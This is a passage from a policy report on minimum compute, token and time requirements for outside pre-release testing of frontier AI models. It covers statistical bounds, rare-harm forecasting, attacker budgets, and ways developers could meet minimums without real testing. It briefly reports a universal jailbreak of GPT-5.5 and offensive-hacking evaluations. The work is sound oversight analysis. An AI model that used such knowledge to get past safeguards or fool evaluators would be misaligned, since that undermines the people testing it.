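p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all five attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 45%, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time fails five times in a row in about one test out of 20.

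| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Tokens for one task, at 50 million per run | Who made this many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 250 million | AISI, on its hacking exercises |
| 10 | 26% | 500 million | The US and UK institutes, for o1 |
| 12 | 22% | 600 million | OpenAI, for GPT-5 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.5 billion | Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 60 | 4.9% | 3 billion | – |
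| 300 | 1.0% | 15 billion | – |

The figure for GPT-5 comes from the Future of Life Institute, which compared what eight developers had published about elicitation in 2025. Google reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which lists earlier evaluations.

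For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation to the bound, which statisticians call the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on networks, uses it to estimate that a claim of damage in under 1% of runs needs a few hundred runs without damage. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number for 1% as 299. The number also depends on how much confidence a regulator wants. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% takes about 45 runs without a failure at 90% confidence and 59 at 95%.

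These bounds apply to one task at a time. If a model failed all 355 runs of AISI's hacking suite (71 tasks, five runs each), its average success rate across the suite would be below about 0.8%. But it could still have a 45% success rate on one task and 0% on the other 70, and that one task might be enough for an attacker.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that the test works. If the task description contains a wrong file name, for example, 300 failures give no more evidence than one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that developers' published counts can't go directly into such a formula. Anthropic counts tasks, each with 30 attempts, while one Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts per task, depending on difficulty.

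### One total, several different tests

A regulator that set a minimum of 15 billion tokens in total would accept all of these tests:

| How the tester spends 15 billion tokens | What it shows if every run fails |
|---|---|
| 1 task, 300 runs of 50 million | Success rate on that task below 1.0% |
| 1 task, 3,000 runs of 5 million | Success rate below 0.1%, but only for successes that take under 5 million tokens |
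| 60 tasks, 5 runs each of 50 million | Success rate on each task below 45% |
| 30 tasks, 5 runs each of 50 million, and 7.5 billion tokens of trial runs | The same 45%, with better prompts and tools |

The 3,000 short runs would be useless on The Last Ones, despite looking best in theory, because no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Google similarly split its machine-learning tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, using budgets of 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, according to the Future of Life Institute. Each budget totals about 32 hours.

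A useful compute minimum would therefore have to set the number of tasks, the runs per task and the tokens per run. Once these are set, a minimum for total compute would additionally cover only the trial runs, which are hard to regulate separately because nobody knows in advance how many a new model will need.

### Rare behaviour across many users

Repeated testing becomes impractical for harmful answers that a model gives once in a million times. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 million trials without a harmful answer. Kaur calculates that 100,000 such trials can only halve the odds that the true rate is about 1 in 72,000 rather than 1 in 144,000. The same result is weaker evidence about rarer harms. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but the calculation is easy to check.

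*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, proposes a way to forecast rare harmful behaviour from a small test. Because a model's answers vary, each question has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, even if none appears in testing. Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities.

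The researchers had one model write 100,000 questions from each of a set of prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They then measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. For most experiments they calculated this likelihood from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, so they did not need to sample thousands of answers.

The forecasting method converts each question's probability p of producing a harmful answer to a score, −ln(−ln p). Statistical theory suggests that the highest score among n questions rises roughly in a straight line with ln n, so the method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extends it to larger numbers of questions. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the top 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst has a 1 in 10,000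 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, and the method multiplies it by the same two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst of 10,000 questions would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They underestimated the worst question's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates give false reassurance. But the average error across all their settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale).

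The method assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers and don't adapt when the model refuses, but determined attackers do adapt. The method also relies on ten data points, so a different set of test questions can change the forecast.

Later work addresses some of these problems. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed to measure each question's probability of producing a harmful answer, by steering a model towards harmful answers, sampling from the steered version and correcting for the steering. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for ways to predict which prompts deserve more attempts when the budget is fixed, which would be better than repeating every prompt equally. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting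 method to agents and trains them to make their worst failures easier to forecast.

These methods work best where a test is short and a tester can make thousands of attempts. Nobody can calculate the probability of a whole 15-hour hacking run from a few tokens. A rule that set a minimum number of runs would also give testers no credit for using a forecast. For questions that a model answers in one reply, it would make more sense to require a minimum number of different questions and access to the token probabilities.

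### Matching an attacker's budget

The EU Code already requires testers to be as good at eliciting a model's capabilities as likely attackers would be. The text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, mentions adapting test-time compute and rate limits to achieve this, but gives no amount. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises developers to consider how much expected adversaries would invest and what alternatives they have. It also suggests leaving a buffer, or treating results as valid only for a limited time, because outsiders find better techniques after a release.

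Matching an attacker's budget is therefore an accepted principle, but no figure has been set, and the right one depends on which attacker a regulator has in mind. McFadyen and colleagues note that testing with a large budget shows what well-resourced actors could achieve, while testing with a small one shows what everyone else could. Wei and colleagues point out that ransomware attackers alone take more than a billion dollars a year from victims, so a criminal group could justify spending a lot on a model.

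Testers would need to spend more than the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's newest range cost $168, so $10,000 would buy about 59 runs. If a model succeeded in 5% of runs, an attacker with that budget would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester who made 12 runs, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, would have a 54% chance of seeing no successes.

To be 95% confident that an attacker with N attempts has less than a 10% chance of success, a tester needs about 28 × N runs in which every attack fails (the exact factor is ln 0.05 / ln 0.9). For 59 attempts, that is about 1,700 runs, which would cost $280,000 at the same price, or 28 times as much as the $10,000 attack. For harmful requests, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, which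 might reduce the number of runs needed.

The calculation is too pessimistic when failures have consequences. Wei and colleagues distinguish between systems an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, and systems where the effects of failed attempts persist, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Repeated attempts help an attacker much more against the first kind.

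An attacker's chance of success also depends on how much progress the attacker keeps after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks whose steps an agent must complete in order. Suppose a task has four steps, the agent succeeds at each one 1% of the time, and it can make 100 step attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is about 1.8%.

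The same test results can therefore support very different claims. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a test in which an agent fails ten times at each of four steps. With 97.5% confidence, this shows that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing in 169 attempts if failure erases all progress. If failure erases no progress, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both claims assume that the agent would do no better at each step in a real attack than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

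### Compute that a token count misses

An attacker can also spend compute on improving the agent before using it. Wei and colleagues tested how much they could improve an agent built on an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, without help from human experts or stronger models. They tried letting it make more attempts, take more steps, rewrite its own prompts, train on its own successful runs and redesign the software around it.

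Eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36, raised the agent's success rate on 36 beginner-level hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting level of 58%. Letting the model rewrite its prompts after failures gave the largest gain. Part of the improvement comes from comparing success over several attempts with a starting figure based on one, so it does not mean that each run became 40% better. A small budget can change a score a great deal, but this model was far weaker than today's best, and a stronger model with good prompts may have less to gain.

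A token count for the final run would miss much of this spending. The tokens a model uses to rewrite its prompts are in earlier runs, and further training uses processor time that isn't counted in tokens per run. Two testers could therefore both report 10 million tokens per run even if one had spent days improving the agent and the other had used it as delivered.

A minimum on total compute could include this work if it counted processor hours or dollars as well as tokens. But a tester could meet that minimum by spending all the processor hours on one unsuccessful round of training. Wei and colleagues' recommendation is harder to satisfy. They say testers should keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the results stop improving, and show that the results have stopped improving.

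### Matching the developer's tests, or a share of training

A regulator could instead require developers to give outside evaluators as much compute as they used in their own largest test. A developer could hardly call that amount impractical, having already used it. The Code's standard of adequate resources for outside evaluators is similar, but an adequate budget could still be smaller than the developer's.

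Equal budgets would also reward developers that test little. By the institute's figures, a company that makes 50 attempts at each task would have to allow outsiders ten times as many attempts as one that makes five, so some companies might run smaller internal tests.

The minimum could also be a percentage of the compute used to train the model. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, 1% would be 10^23. If the model needed 2 × 10^12 operations per token (a suitable assumption for one that uses about a trillion parameters), that would be enough for 50 billion tokens, almost three times the maximum for AISI's hacking suite. The developer would know the figure before testing began, and the models trained with the most compute would get the most testing.

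Training compute is a poor guide to how much testing a model needs, though. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers and give it much of the larger model's ability with less compute, so a minimum based on training compute would be too small for its abilities. Larger models also use more compute per token, so a model trained with ten times the compute would not get ten times as many tokens of testing.

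Under the Code, training compute is one possible trigger for lighter tests during development, but the appendix on evaluations does not use it to set the size of evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's description of developers' safety frameworks includes no minimum amount of compute. These documents state the aim of matching the attacker, but they at most imply that testers and attackers should have equal budgets, and they mention setting test compute as a share of training compute only as an idea.

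### Who pays

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's range cost $168 for 73.1 million tokens, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, AISI's 12 runs cost roughly $2,000, and the 71 hacking exercises with five runs each would cost at most about $41,000. With 300 runs per exercise, the maximum would be about $2.4 million and more than a trillion tokens, which would take a year at the rate limit assumed earlier. Prices vary between models, and GPT-6 Astra's median run on the same range cost two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

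A five-figure bill is small for a company that trains frontier models but may be large for a nonprofit or a new government institute. Under the Code, the developer pays, though smaller companies can ask the EU's AI Office for support. A developer can supply the tokens for less than the public price because it runs the servers itself.

Repeated runs require staff time as well as compute. The tokens for 300 failed runs on a single task would cost about $34,500, and one person would need about 19 working days to read the transcripts at the pace assumed earlier. A rule that made developers pay for the tokens but not for the readers could leave evaluators with more results than they could check.

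An advantage of setting the minimum in dollars is that the same sum would buy more tokens for testers and attackers alike as prices fell. But a developer that tests its own model doesn't pay the public price, so the rule would have to specify whether the $40,000 is measured at that price or at the developer's own cost.

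## How a minimum can be met without adequate testing

A developer could give an evaluator 20 business days, 50 million tokens per run and $40,000 of compute, and the test could still be poor. The cause is usually a technical fault rather than cheating. Logins fail, models repeat themselves, and software records error messages as wrong answers. A more careful definition of what counts toward the minimum can prevent much of this, but each refinement adds expense, takes time or makes the launch date less certain.

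### Days that pass without testing

Chen warns that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of evaluation. In a hypothetical 20-business-day window, the login doesn't work until day 3, and the rate limit is a tenth of the agreed level from day 3 to day 7. The service is down on day 11, and on day 16 the developer replaces the checkpoint with the one it will release. The evaluator can therefore work at full speed on only 12 of the 20 days, and can test the release checkpoint on only five.

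A rule could count only active testing days, meaning days on which the evaluator could use the model at working speed. It would then have to define what pauses and resumes the count.

| What goes wrong | Counting rule | What the rule costs |
|---|---|---|
| The login does not work | The clock starts with the first successful test run | The start may also slip because the evaluator's own software is not ready |
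| The rate limit is too low | A day counts only if the evaluator could use, say, 80% of an agreed number of tokens per minute | The developer must reserve servers it could use for customers |
| The service is down | The clock stops until the service returns | The launch date can move at short notice |
| The developer replaces the checkpoint | All or part of the clock restarts | Late fixes become expensive |
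| Another tester has the model first | Each evaluator has its own clock | Testing takes longer, or more people hold an unreleased model at once |

A low rate limit can keep an evaluator from finishing its tests in time, even with daily access. At a tenth of the 2 million tokens a minute assumed earlier, AISI's suite of 71 hacking exercises would take up to 62 days instead of six.

Both sides can keep the necessary records, because the developer's servers log each request and the evaluator's software logs each reply. They need to agree on the threshold for counting a day as lost before testing starts, because an evaluator who wants more time has a reason to count a slow day as lost and a developer with a launch date has a reason not to.

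A developer may also suspend testing. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations in 2026 after a security episode, while it tightened containment and monitoring. The pause may well have been the right decision. But if a rule counted calendar days, a pause like this during an evaluator's testing window would use up part of the window without the evaluator running a cyber test.

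### When the model changes

METR received OpenAI's o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and o1-preview on 3 September, and finished testing both on 9 September. If a developer could count from the first model in a family, o1-preview would count as having 12 days of testing, although METR had it for six.

Restarting the full testing period for every new version would close this gap, but it would cause long delays. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the suspected bug alone could have pushed back the end of a 20-day testing period by eight days. AEF-1, as Chen quotes it, describes at least 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems", but a checkpoint that differs from the last one by a few days of training is rarely that novel.

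A restart can also discourage a developer from fixing problems. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. A universal jailbreak gets around a model's safeguards for requests in general. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix in the launch version, but AISI could not properly check the final configuration.

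Here the testing time did not cover the safeguards that the public would actually meet. A rule that restarted the whole clock would have required AISI to repeat its hacking tests, though the change to the safeguards gave little reason to do so. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to leave a flaw unfixed until after launch. It would take less work to restart the clock only for the tests that the change affects, with perhaps three to five days to rerun them. The evaluator should have the final say on which tests those are, because the developer knows best what it changed but also gains most from a short list.

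### When another tester goes first

In September 2026, allies disagreed over the order in which governments test models. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

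Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee and pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

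The American official described the practice as policy for every new frontier model. But eWeek notes that the US government also reviewed the earlier Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected American organisations, and AISI was still able to test it. An American review therefore does not have to shut out the British testers, though it did with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to Bloomberg.

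Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the news of the reversal on 11 October. Twelve of those days were weekdays, so an evaluator whose 20-business-day window opened on the day of the report would have lost 12 of its 20 days.

If a rule requires 20 days of outside testing without naming the evaluator, a developer can meet it with one government's review while another government gets no time with the model. A government may also spend its time with the model on something other than testing. The stated aim of the American request was to secure US systems, which is useful but doesn't establish what the model can do.

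Giving each evaluator its own testing period would solve both problems, but testing in sequence is slow. The American executive order lets officials ask for up to 30 days. If AISI then had 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, the two reviews could take 58 days. If a developer handed over its model 30 days before a fixed launch and the American review used all of them, AISI would have no time to test.

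The wait also depends on how quickly the first tester can work. The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has lost staff and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A small team might test a model quickly but narrowly, or take the full 30 days because it has several models to test.

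If both governments tested at the same time, they could finish within the 30 days. But foreign officials would then have the model before American agencies had finished securing their own systems, which the White House wanted to avoid. Both teams would also need the developer's support in the same weeks. And the UK can't impose simultaneous testing by itself. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, how long the restored access would last, he said countries relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

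### Waste and deliberate idling

A developer could deliberately use up the testing period by sending login details late, keeping an outside tester's rate limit low or answering questions slowly, and each delay would look like an ordinary fault. The published accounts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 describe bugs, late checkpoints and short testing windows, but don't show that a developer caused a delay on purpose. Anthropic did decide to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, apparently at a government's request, but that was a refusal of access rather than a delay during a testing period.

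Published accounts don't reliably show how often idling happens, because developers approve some evaluators' reports, and an evaluator who depends on the same company for access to the next model has a reason not to accuse it.

A rule can discourage slow repairs without establishing whether they are deliberate. A slow repair does not postpone the launch if the minimum testing period keeps running during a fault. Pausing the period until the fault is fixed would make every day of delay postpone the launch, so honest but disorganised developers and dishonest ones would both have a reason to fix a broken login quickly. Comparing access speeds would help too. If a developer's own testers could use 20 times as many tokens per minute as outside testers in the same week, the developer should have to explain why.

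Stopping the clock gives evaluators some power to delay a competitor's launch or extend their own contracts. A rule could limit this by stopping the clock only for faults that appear in both sides' logs and naming someone outside both organisations to settle disputes within a day or two. That person would need to be appointed before the first dispute and paid to be available.

### Tokens that add nothing new

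An agent's software usually sends the model the whole record of the run at every step. If each step adds k tokens to the record, then after n steps the model has processed

total tokens = k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole record every time, the total after 223 steps is about 50 million tokens. Only 446,000 of those are new text, and the other 99% come from rereading.

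This can make a model that repeats itself late in a run appear to be doing a lot of work. If the model had got stuck after step 150 and kept repeating the same command, it would have used 22.7 million tokens up to that point and 27.3 million afterwards. The run would have met a 50-million-token minimum, even though more than half of the tokens added nothing to the test. Software that replaces old text with summaries reduces the rereading, but not the kind of repetition that Model E showed in the international joint tests.

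Testers could report separately how many tokens the model wrote, how many it read from tools for the first time, and how many it reread. A minimum that counted only new tokens would be much harder to meet through rereading. But the model needs to reread the record to choose its next step, so rereading isn't necessarily waste. Such a minimum would also be hard to compare with published budgets, which often count all tokens, and it would favour models that write a lot.

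New tokens can also be repetitive, so the rule needs a test for progress too. For example, it could end a run after three answers that mean the same thing and use the remaining tokens for a fresh attempt. Without such a test, a minimum per run could oblige a tester to keep a stuck model going until it had used its allowance. However, the test would end some runs just before the model produced a new idea. Testers could check how often this happens by letting a random tenth of the stuck runs continue to the full limit.

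Publishing the tokens used on each task would let others check all this. The medians that Help Net Security gave for runs on AISI's newest range are a start, but they don't show whether the longest runs were productive. A log with one line per run would show this if it gave the task, the tokens of each kind, the reason the run ended and the result. The log would reveal little about how to carry out an attack, but it could reveal how efficient an unreleased model is. Developers may regard that as a trade secret, so they might want to publish the log only at launch.

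### A score made of error messages

An evaluation can produce a clean log without actually testing the model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions by running ten models through them. One of them, SecEval, has 2,189 multiple-choice questions. Its instructions limit each answer to five tokens, which should be enough for a few letters.

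The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any request with a limit below 16 tokens. Their limit was lower, so the service rejected all 2,189 requests. The evaluation software stored each error message as though the model had written it, then searched the text for the letters A to D. A few of those letters happened to match the correct answers, so the software reported a score of 0.3%, or about seven questions. When the researchers raised the limit to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

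This test would have met a minimum number of runs. It would also have met a minimum number of days if the evaluator had found the fault too late or not at all. It would not have met a minimum number of tokens, because the model wrote none.

Counting tokens would not have caught a different fault in the same study. CyberMetric, another of the benchmarks, ends its prompt with an instruction to answer in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Google's Gemma-4 copied the X instead of replacing it with its choice, and in one example it repeated the phrase until it reached the token limit. Of its 500 replies, 473 contained text but no usable answer, and it scored 4.0% on questions where the typical unaffected model scored 91.9%. Removing the placeholder restored valid answers.

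Counting only valid replies towards a minimum can lead to the opposite error, a score that is too high. On a task in a third benchmark, Gemma-4 gave only two usable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. The scoring software left out the unusable replies and reported 100%. If it had counted them as wrong, the score would have been 0.2%. When the researchers corrected the set-up, the model scored 70.9%.

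A sound rule would require testers to fix the fault and rerun the invalid attempts, without quietly dropping them or marking them as failures. Only the reruns would count towards the minimum. Berriche and colleagues also recommend that testers report the share of invalid replies and keep the raw output, so that others can rescore it without the model.

The rule requires extra runs and some judgement, because a refusal, an empty reply or nonsense may come from the set-up or from the model itself. Software can do most of the sorting. The researchers used a language model to extract and grade the answers, and when people checked it on 120 deliberately difficult cases, it was right on 113. Storing raw output is riskier for tests of dangerous abilities, since successful runs may contain working attacks or instructions for weapons. Evaluators would have to keep these records secure and could show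 them only to a few reviewers.

This case is limited evidence. The failure on SecEval affected one model through one provider, and the study covers question-answering benchmarks, not the long hacking runs that inform release decisions. Berriche and colleagues expect that similar mechanical faults may occur in other fields but did not test this. A competent evaluator would also probably notice a score of 0.3%, which is far worse than guessing.

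Smaller errors are harder to spot. A difference in the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words changed one model's CyberMetric score from 17.2% to 57.2%, and either figure would look plausible for a weak model. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is also reassuring, so a developer has less reason to check whether the software worked. The environment faults in the international joint tests suggest that agent tests have similar problems.

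### Compute spent on settled questions

Repeating a working test can also be of little use. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its newest cyber range, and that the OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. The result was valuable because it showed an ability that AISI had not seen before, but running the test many more times on the same model would add very little.

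Rerunning a solved test could still meet a compute minimum. Suppose a regulator required 17.75 billion tokens, the maximum for AISI's 71 hacking exercises. At 73.1 million tokens per median run, a tester could reach that total by running GPT-6.2 Astra through the solved range about 243 times. This would cost about $41,000, the same as the hacking suite, but take almost no staff time, because nobody would need to study the repeated successes for signs of a hidden weakness in the test.

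Running many different tests does not guarantee more information either. Berriche and colleagues compared the scores of their ten models on 23 tasks and found that a single dimension, roughly how strong a model is overall, accounted for 95.25% of the variation. After the first few tasks, further ones mostly confirm which models are strong. The figure somewhat overstates how much the tasks overlap, because the models ranged from small specialised ones to GPT-5.4, and overall strength will dominate any comparison of such unequal models. A regulator comparing two versions of one frontier model might learn more from the remaining variation. Still, a minimum based on the number of benchmarks or tokens would count additional similar tasks even if they added little information.

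The tests may also address a question that no longer matters to the release. By the time OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, AISI had rated it the most capable model on individual cyber tasks. OpenAI's case for a public release depended on safeguards meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. Another 10 billion tokens of hacking exercises would have measured the model's skill more precisely, but the open question was whether people could get around the safeguards. Six hours of expert work did more to answer that question than any amount of compute used on the exercises could have.

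To close this gap, a rule could ask testers to write down beforehand which results would change the release decision, and count only the compute spent on tests that could produce those results. It should still allow a small share of the compute, perhaps a tenth, for tasks that earlier models always solved, because if a new model fails one of those, the test set-up is probably broken.

Such a list takes time to write and may be wrong. Evaluators find some dangers only by exploring, and that exploration would not count under a strict version of the rule. A developer that wrote its own list could also leave out questions it would rather not ask. Someone outside the company would therefore have to approve the list, and would need to understand the model well enough to notice what is missing. The compute minimum would then no longer be simple to check.

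### Audit days and flight hours

Other fields have used fixed minimum times for years, and some of their counting rules address the same weaknesses. The International Accreditation Forum coordinated the organisations overseeing certification companies. Its document MD 5 sets how many days auditors should spend on a company that wants a certificate, such as one for quality management. The number depends mainly on how many staff the company has. A company with 100 employees starts at seven auditor days for its first quality audit. The certifier may reduce this by at most 30% and must give written reasons.

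MD 5 counts time much as a rule on active testing days would. An audit day is normally eight hours, travel and breaks don't count towards the time on site, and a certifier can't plan fewer days by making each one longer. MD 5 also limits how much of the total can go to planning and writing reports. Scaling audit time to headcount works because a company's headcount is known in advance and gives some indication of how much there is to inspect. AI models have no equivalent measure, since even training compute is a poor guide to how much there is to test.

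There is some evidence from financial auditing that time matters. In *Audit Effort and Earnings Management* (2008), Caramanis and Lennox studied nearly 10,000 audits of Greek companies and found that companies were more likely to have reported profits that looked inflated when their auditors had worked fewer hours. The study measured hours actually worked, which are comparable to active testing days rather than to the length of an access window. The link may not be causal, and the study doesn't identify how many hours are enough. The comparison with AI testing is also limited because auditors check accounts against known rules, while an evaluator may not know what kind of failure to look for.

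A badly chosen minimum can fail to exclude the cases that prompted it, as the American rule for airline pilots shows. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, and investigators blamed the captain's response to a stall warning. In response, Congress passed a law in 2010 that led to a general minimum of 1,500 flight hours for first officers, who had previously needed only about 250. Yet both pilots on the Colgan flight already had more than 1,500 hours, and the captain had over 3,000.

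The *Pilot Source Study* (2010), by a group of American aviation academics, looked for a link between flight hours and performance among about 2,000 newly hired pilots at regional airlines. Those who arrived with 500 to 1,000 hours did best in the airlines' training. This doesn't show that additional hours made pilots worse, since airlines may have hired people with so few hours only when they were unusually promising. Many of the researchers also worked at universities that train pilots and benefit when a degree counts for more than hours. The rule does let graduates of approved aviation degree courses qualify with 1,000 hours, and military pilots with 750.

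Flight hours are also supposed to make the pilot better, whereas testing is supposed to find out what a model can already do, so regulators can't use the study of pilots to decide how long an evaluation should last. A testing minimum could more easily copy how the rule divides the hours. The 1,500 hours must include, among other things, 500 hours of cross-country flying, 100 hours at night and 75 hours on instruments, so a pilot can't reach the total just by circling an airfield in good weather. A testing minimum could similarly reserve days for the final checkpoint and tokens for tasks that no earlier model has solved. Pilots must also pass a written exam and a flight test, so logging 1,500 hours isn't enough to qualify.

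## Rules that could complete or replace a fixed number

AI testing has no second check like the exam and flight test for pilots, but four rules could provide one. Testers could continue until the results stop improving. Regulators could set longer minimums for newer models. Evaluators could publish whether they had enough time and access. Evaluators could also work with a company throughout the year, whether or not a launch is near.

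### Testing until the results stop improving

A stopping rule turns the success curve into a procedure:

1. Give every run the minimum token budget.
2. Let the runs that have not succeeded continue to twice that budget.
3. Work out how many percentage points the extra tokens added to the success rate.
4. Stop if the gain is below a threshold chosen beforehand. Otherwise return to step 2, until the budget reaches a cap.

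The advantage of this rule is that the model's results determine how much testing it gets. A weak model that gets stuck early needs little testing, a strong one gets a longer test, and nobody has to revise the number every year. Doubling the budget also wastes little. Even if the tester restarts every run from scratch at each step, the total stays below twice the final budget (for example, 50 + 100 + 200 million tokens is 350 million).

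The procedure needs a minimum starting budget because the curve is also flat before the first success. No model finished AISI's range The Last Ones with fewer than about 30 million tokens. A tester who counted only completed attacks and started at 1 million tokens would see no successes at 1 million or 2 million, and would stop.

The HealthBench curve that McFadyen and colleagues published shows how the rule would work with a threshold of 0.3 points per doubling. That is roughly where they call a curve flat, though they use that line only to describe curves and don't propose it as a stopping rule. A tester would start at the usual 16,000 tokens per run. Going from there to 10 million tokens, more than nine doublings, added 0.3 points on average, or about 0.03 per doubling, so the test would end at 32,000 tokens.

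On FrontierMath, a tester would start at 1 million tokens. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens, or 3.3 doublings, added 11.7 points on average, which is 3.5 per doubling if the gain came evenly. That is more than ten times the threshold, so the tester would go on to 2, 4 and 8 million tokens and then reach the study's limit of 10 million, where most of the newer models were still improving.

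Without a cap, a tester could keep doubling the token budget for a very long time. Success on FrontierMath was 62.5% at 10 million tokens. If each further doubling added 3.5 points, the curve would reach 100% only at about 16 billion tokens per run, which would cost around $37,000 at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. The curve would surely flatten before that, but the tester can't know where. Time is also a limit, since going from 400 million to 800 million tokens takes three and a half days at GPT-6.2 Astra's pace on AISI's newest range. A tester who reaches the cap with the curve still rising should report the score as a lower bound and publish the slope, so that readers can estimate what an attacker with more money would get.

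The threshold is hard to apply to small tests. If none of FrontierMath's 60 runs per feedback condition succeeds during a doubling, the true gain could still be as high as about 5 points by the rule of three (3/60). Ruling out a gain of 0.3 points takes about 1,000 runs, and more if several runs share a task. AISI's 355 hacking runs could rule out a gain of about 0.8 points. A regulator would therefore have to accept a looser threshold than 0.3 points or pay for many more runs.

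A flat curve may also reflect poor tools or a poor set-up. Performance on HealthBench appears to level off at 16,000 tokens, but letting models submit more than one answer raised the success rate by 14.2 points, counting any run above a fixed mark as a success. The models got 90% of that gain within three answers. A tester who allowed only one answer would probably have seen an equally flat curve at a lower level. Refusals also flatten a curve, and extra tokens would hardly have helped GPT-5.6 Sol while it was refusing most attack tasks.

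A developer in a hurry would therefore gain from testing with bad tools, because the curve would flatten sooner and the test could end. One safeguard would be to require testers to change the prompt, the tools or the number of answers on a sample of failed tasks before they accept a flat curve. If the score changed, they would start doubling again.

### Longer minimums for newer models

A single minimum requires as much testing for a small fix as for a new generation of model. Graded minimums could require 10 business days for a minor update, 20 for a substantially new model and 30 for one whose first results alarm the testers. These figures are illustrative but close to AISI's estimates of one to two weeks for a round of automated tests and 23 to 28 business days for all three of its tiers.

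Grading makes sense mainly because evaluators are scarce. A team with 240 working days a year would use all of them if it tested twelve models for 20 days each. If it instead tested three alarming models for 30 days each and nine minor updates for 10 days each, it would use 180 days and have 60 left over. The riskiest models would also get 50% more time.

The difficulty is that the grade depends on how capable the model is, which is what testing is supposed to determine. A developer could also split one large jump into several small ones. If an update counts as minor when it adds less than 5 points on some benchmark, five updates of 4 points each would put the newest model 20 points ahead of the last fully tested model. Regulators can prevent this by comparing each new model with that model instead of the last release.

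It then matters who decides the grade. Developers already grade their own models for other purposes. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI writes and applies the criteria. A developer knows best what changed in training, but if the grade also set the length of testing, a lower grade would let the developer launch earlier.

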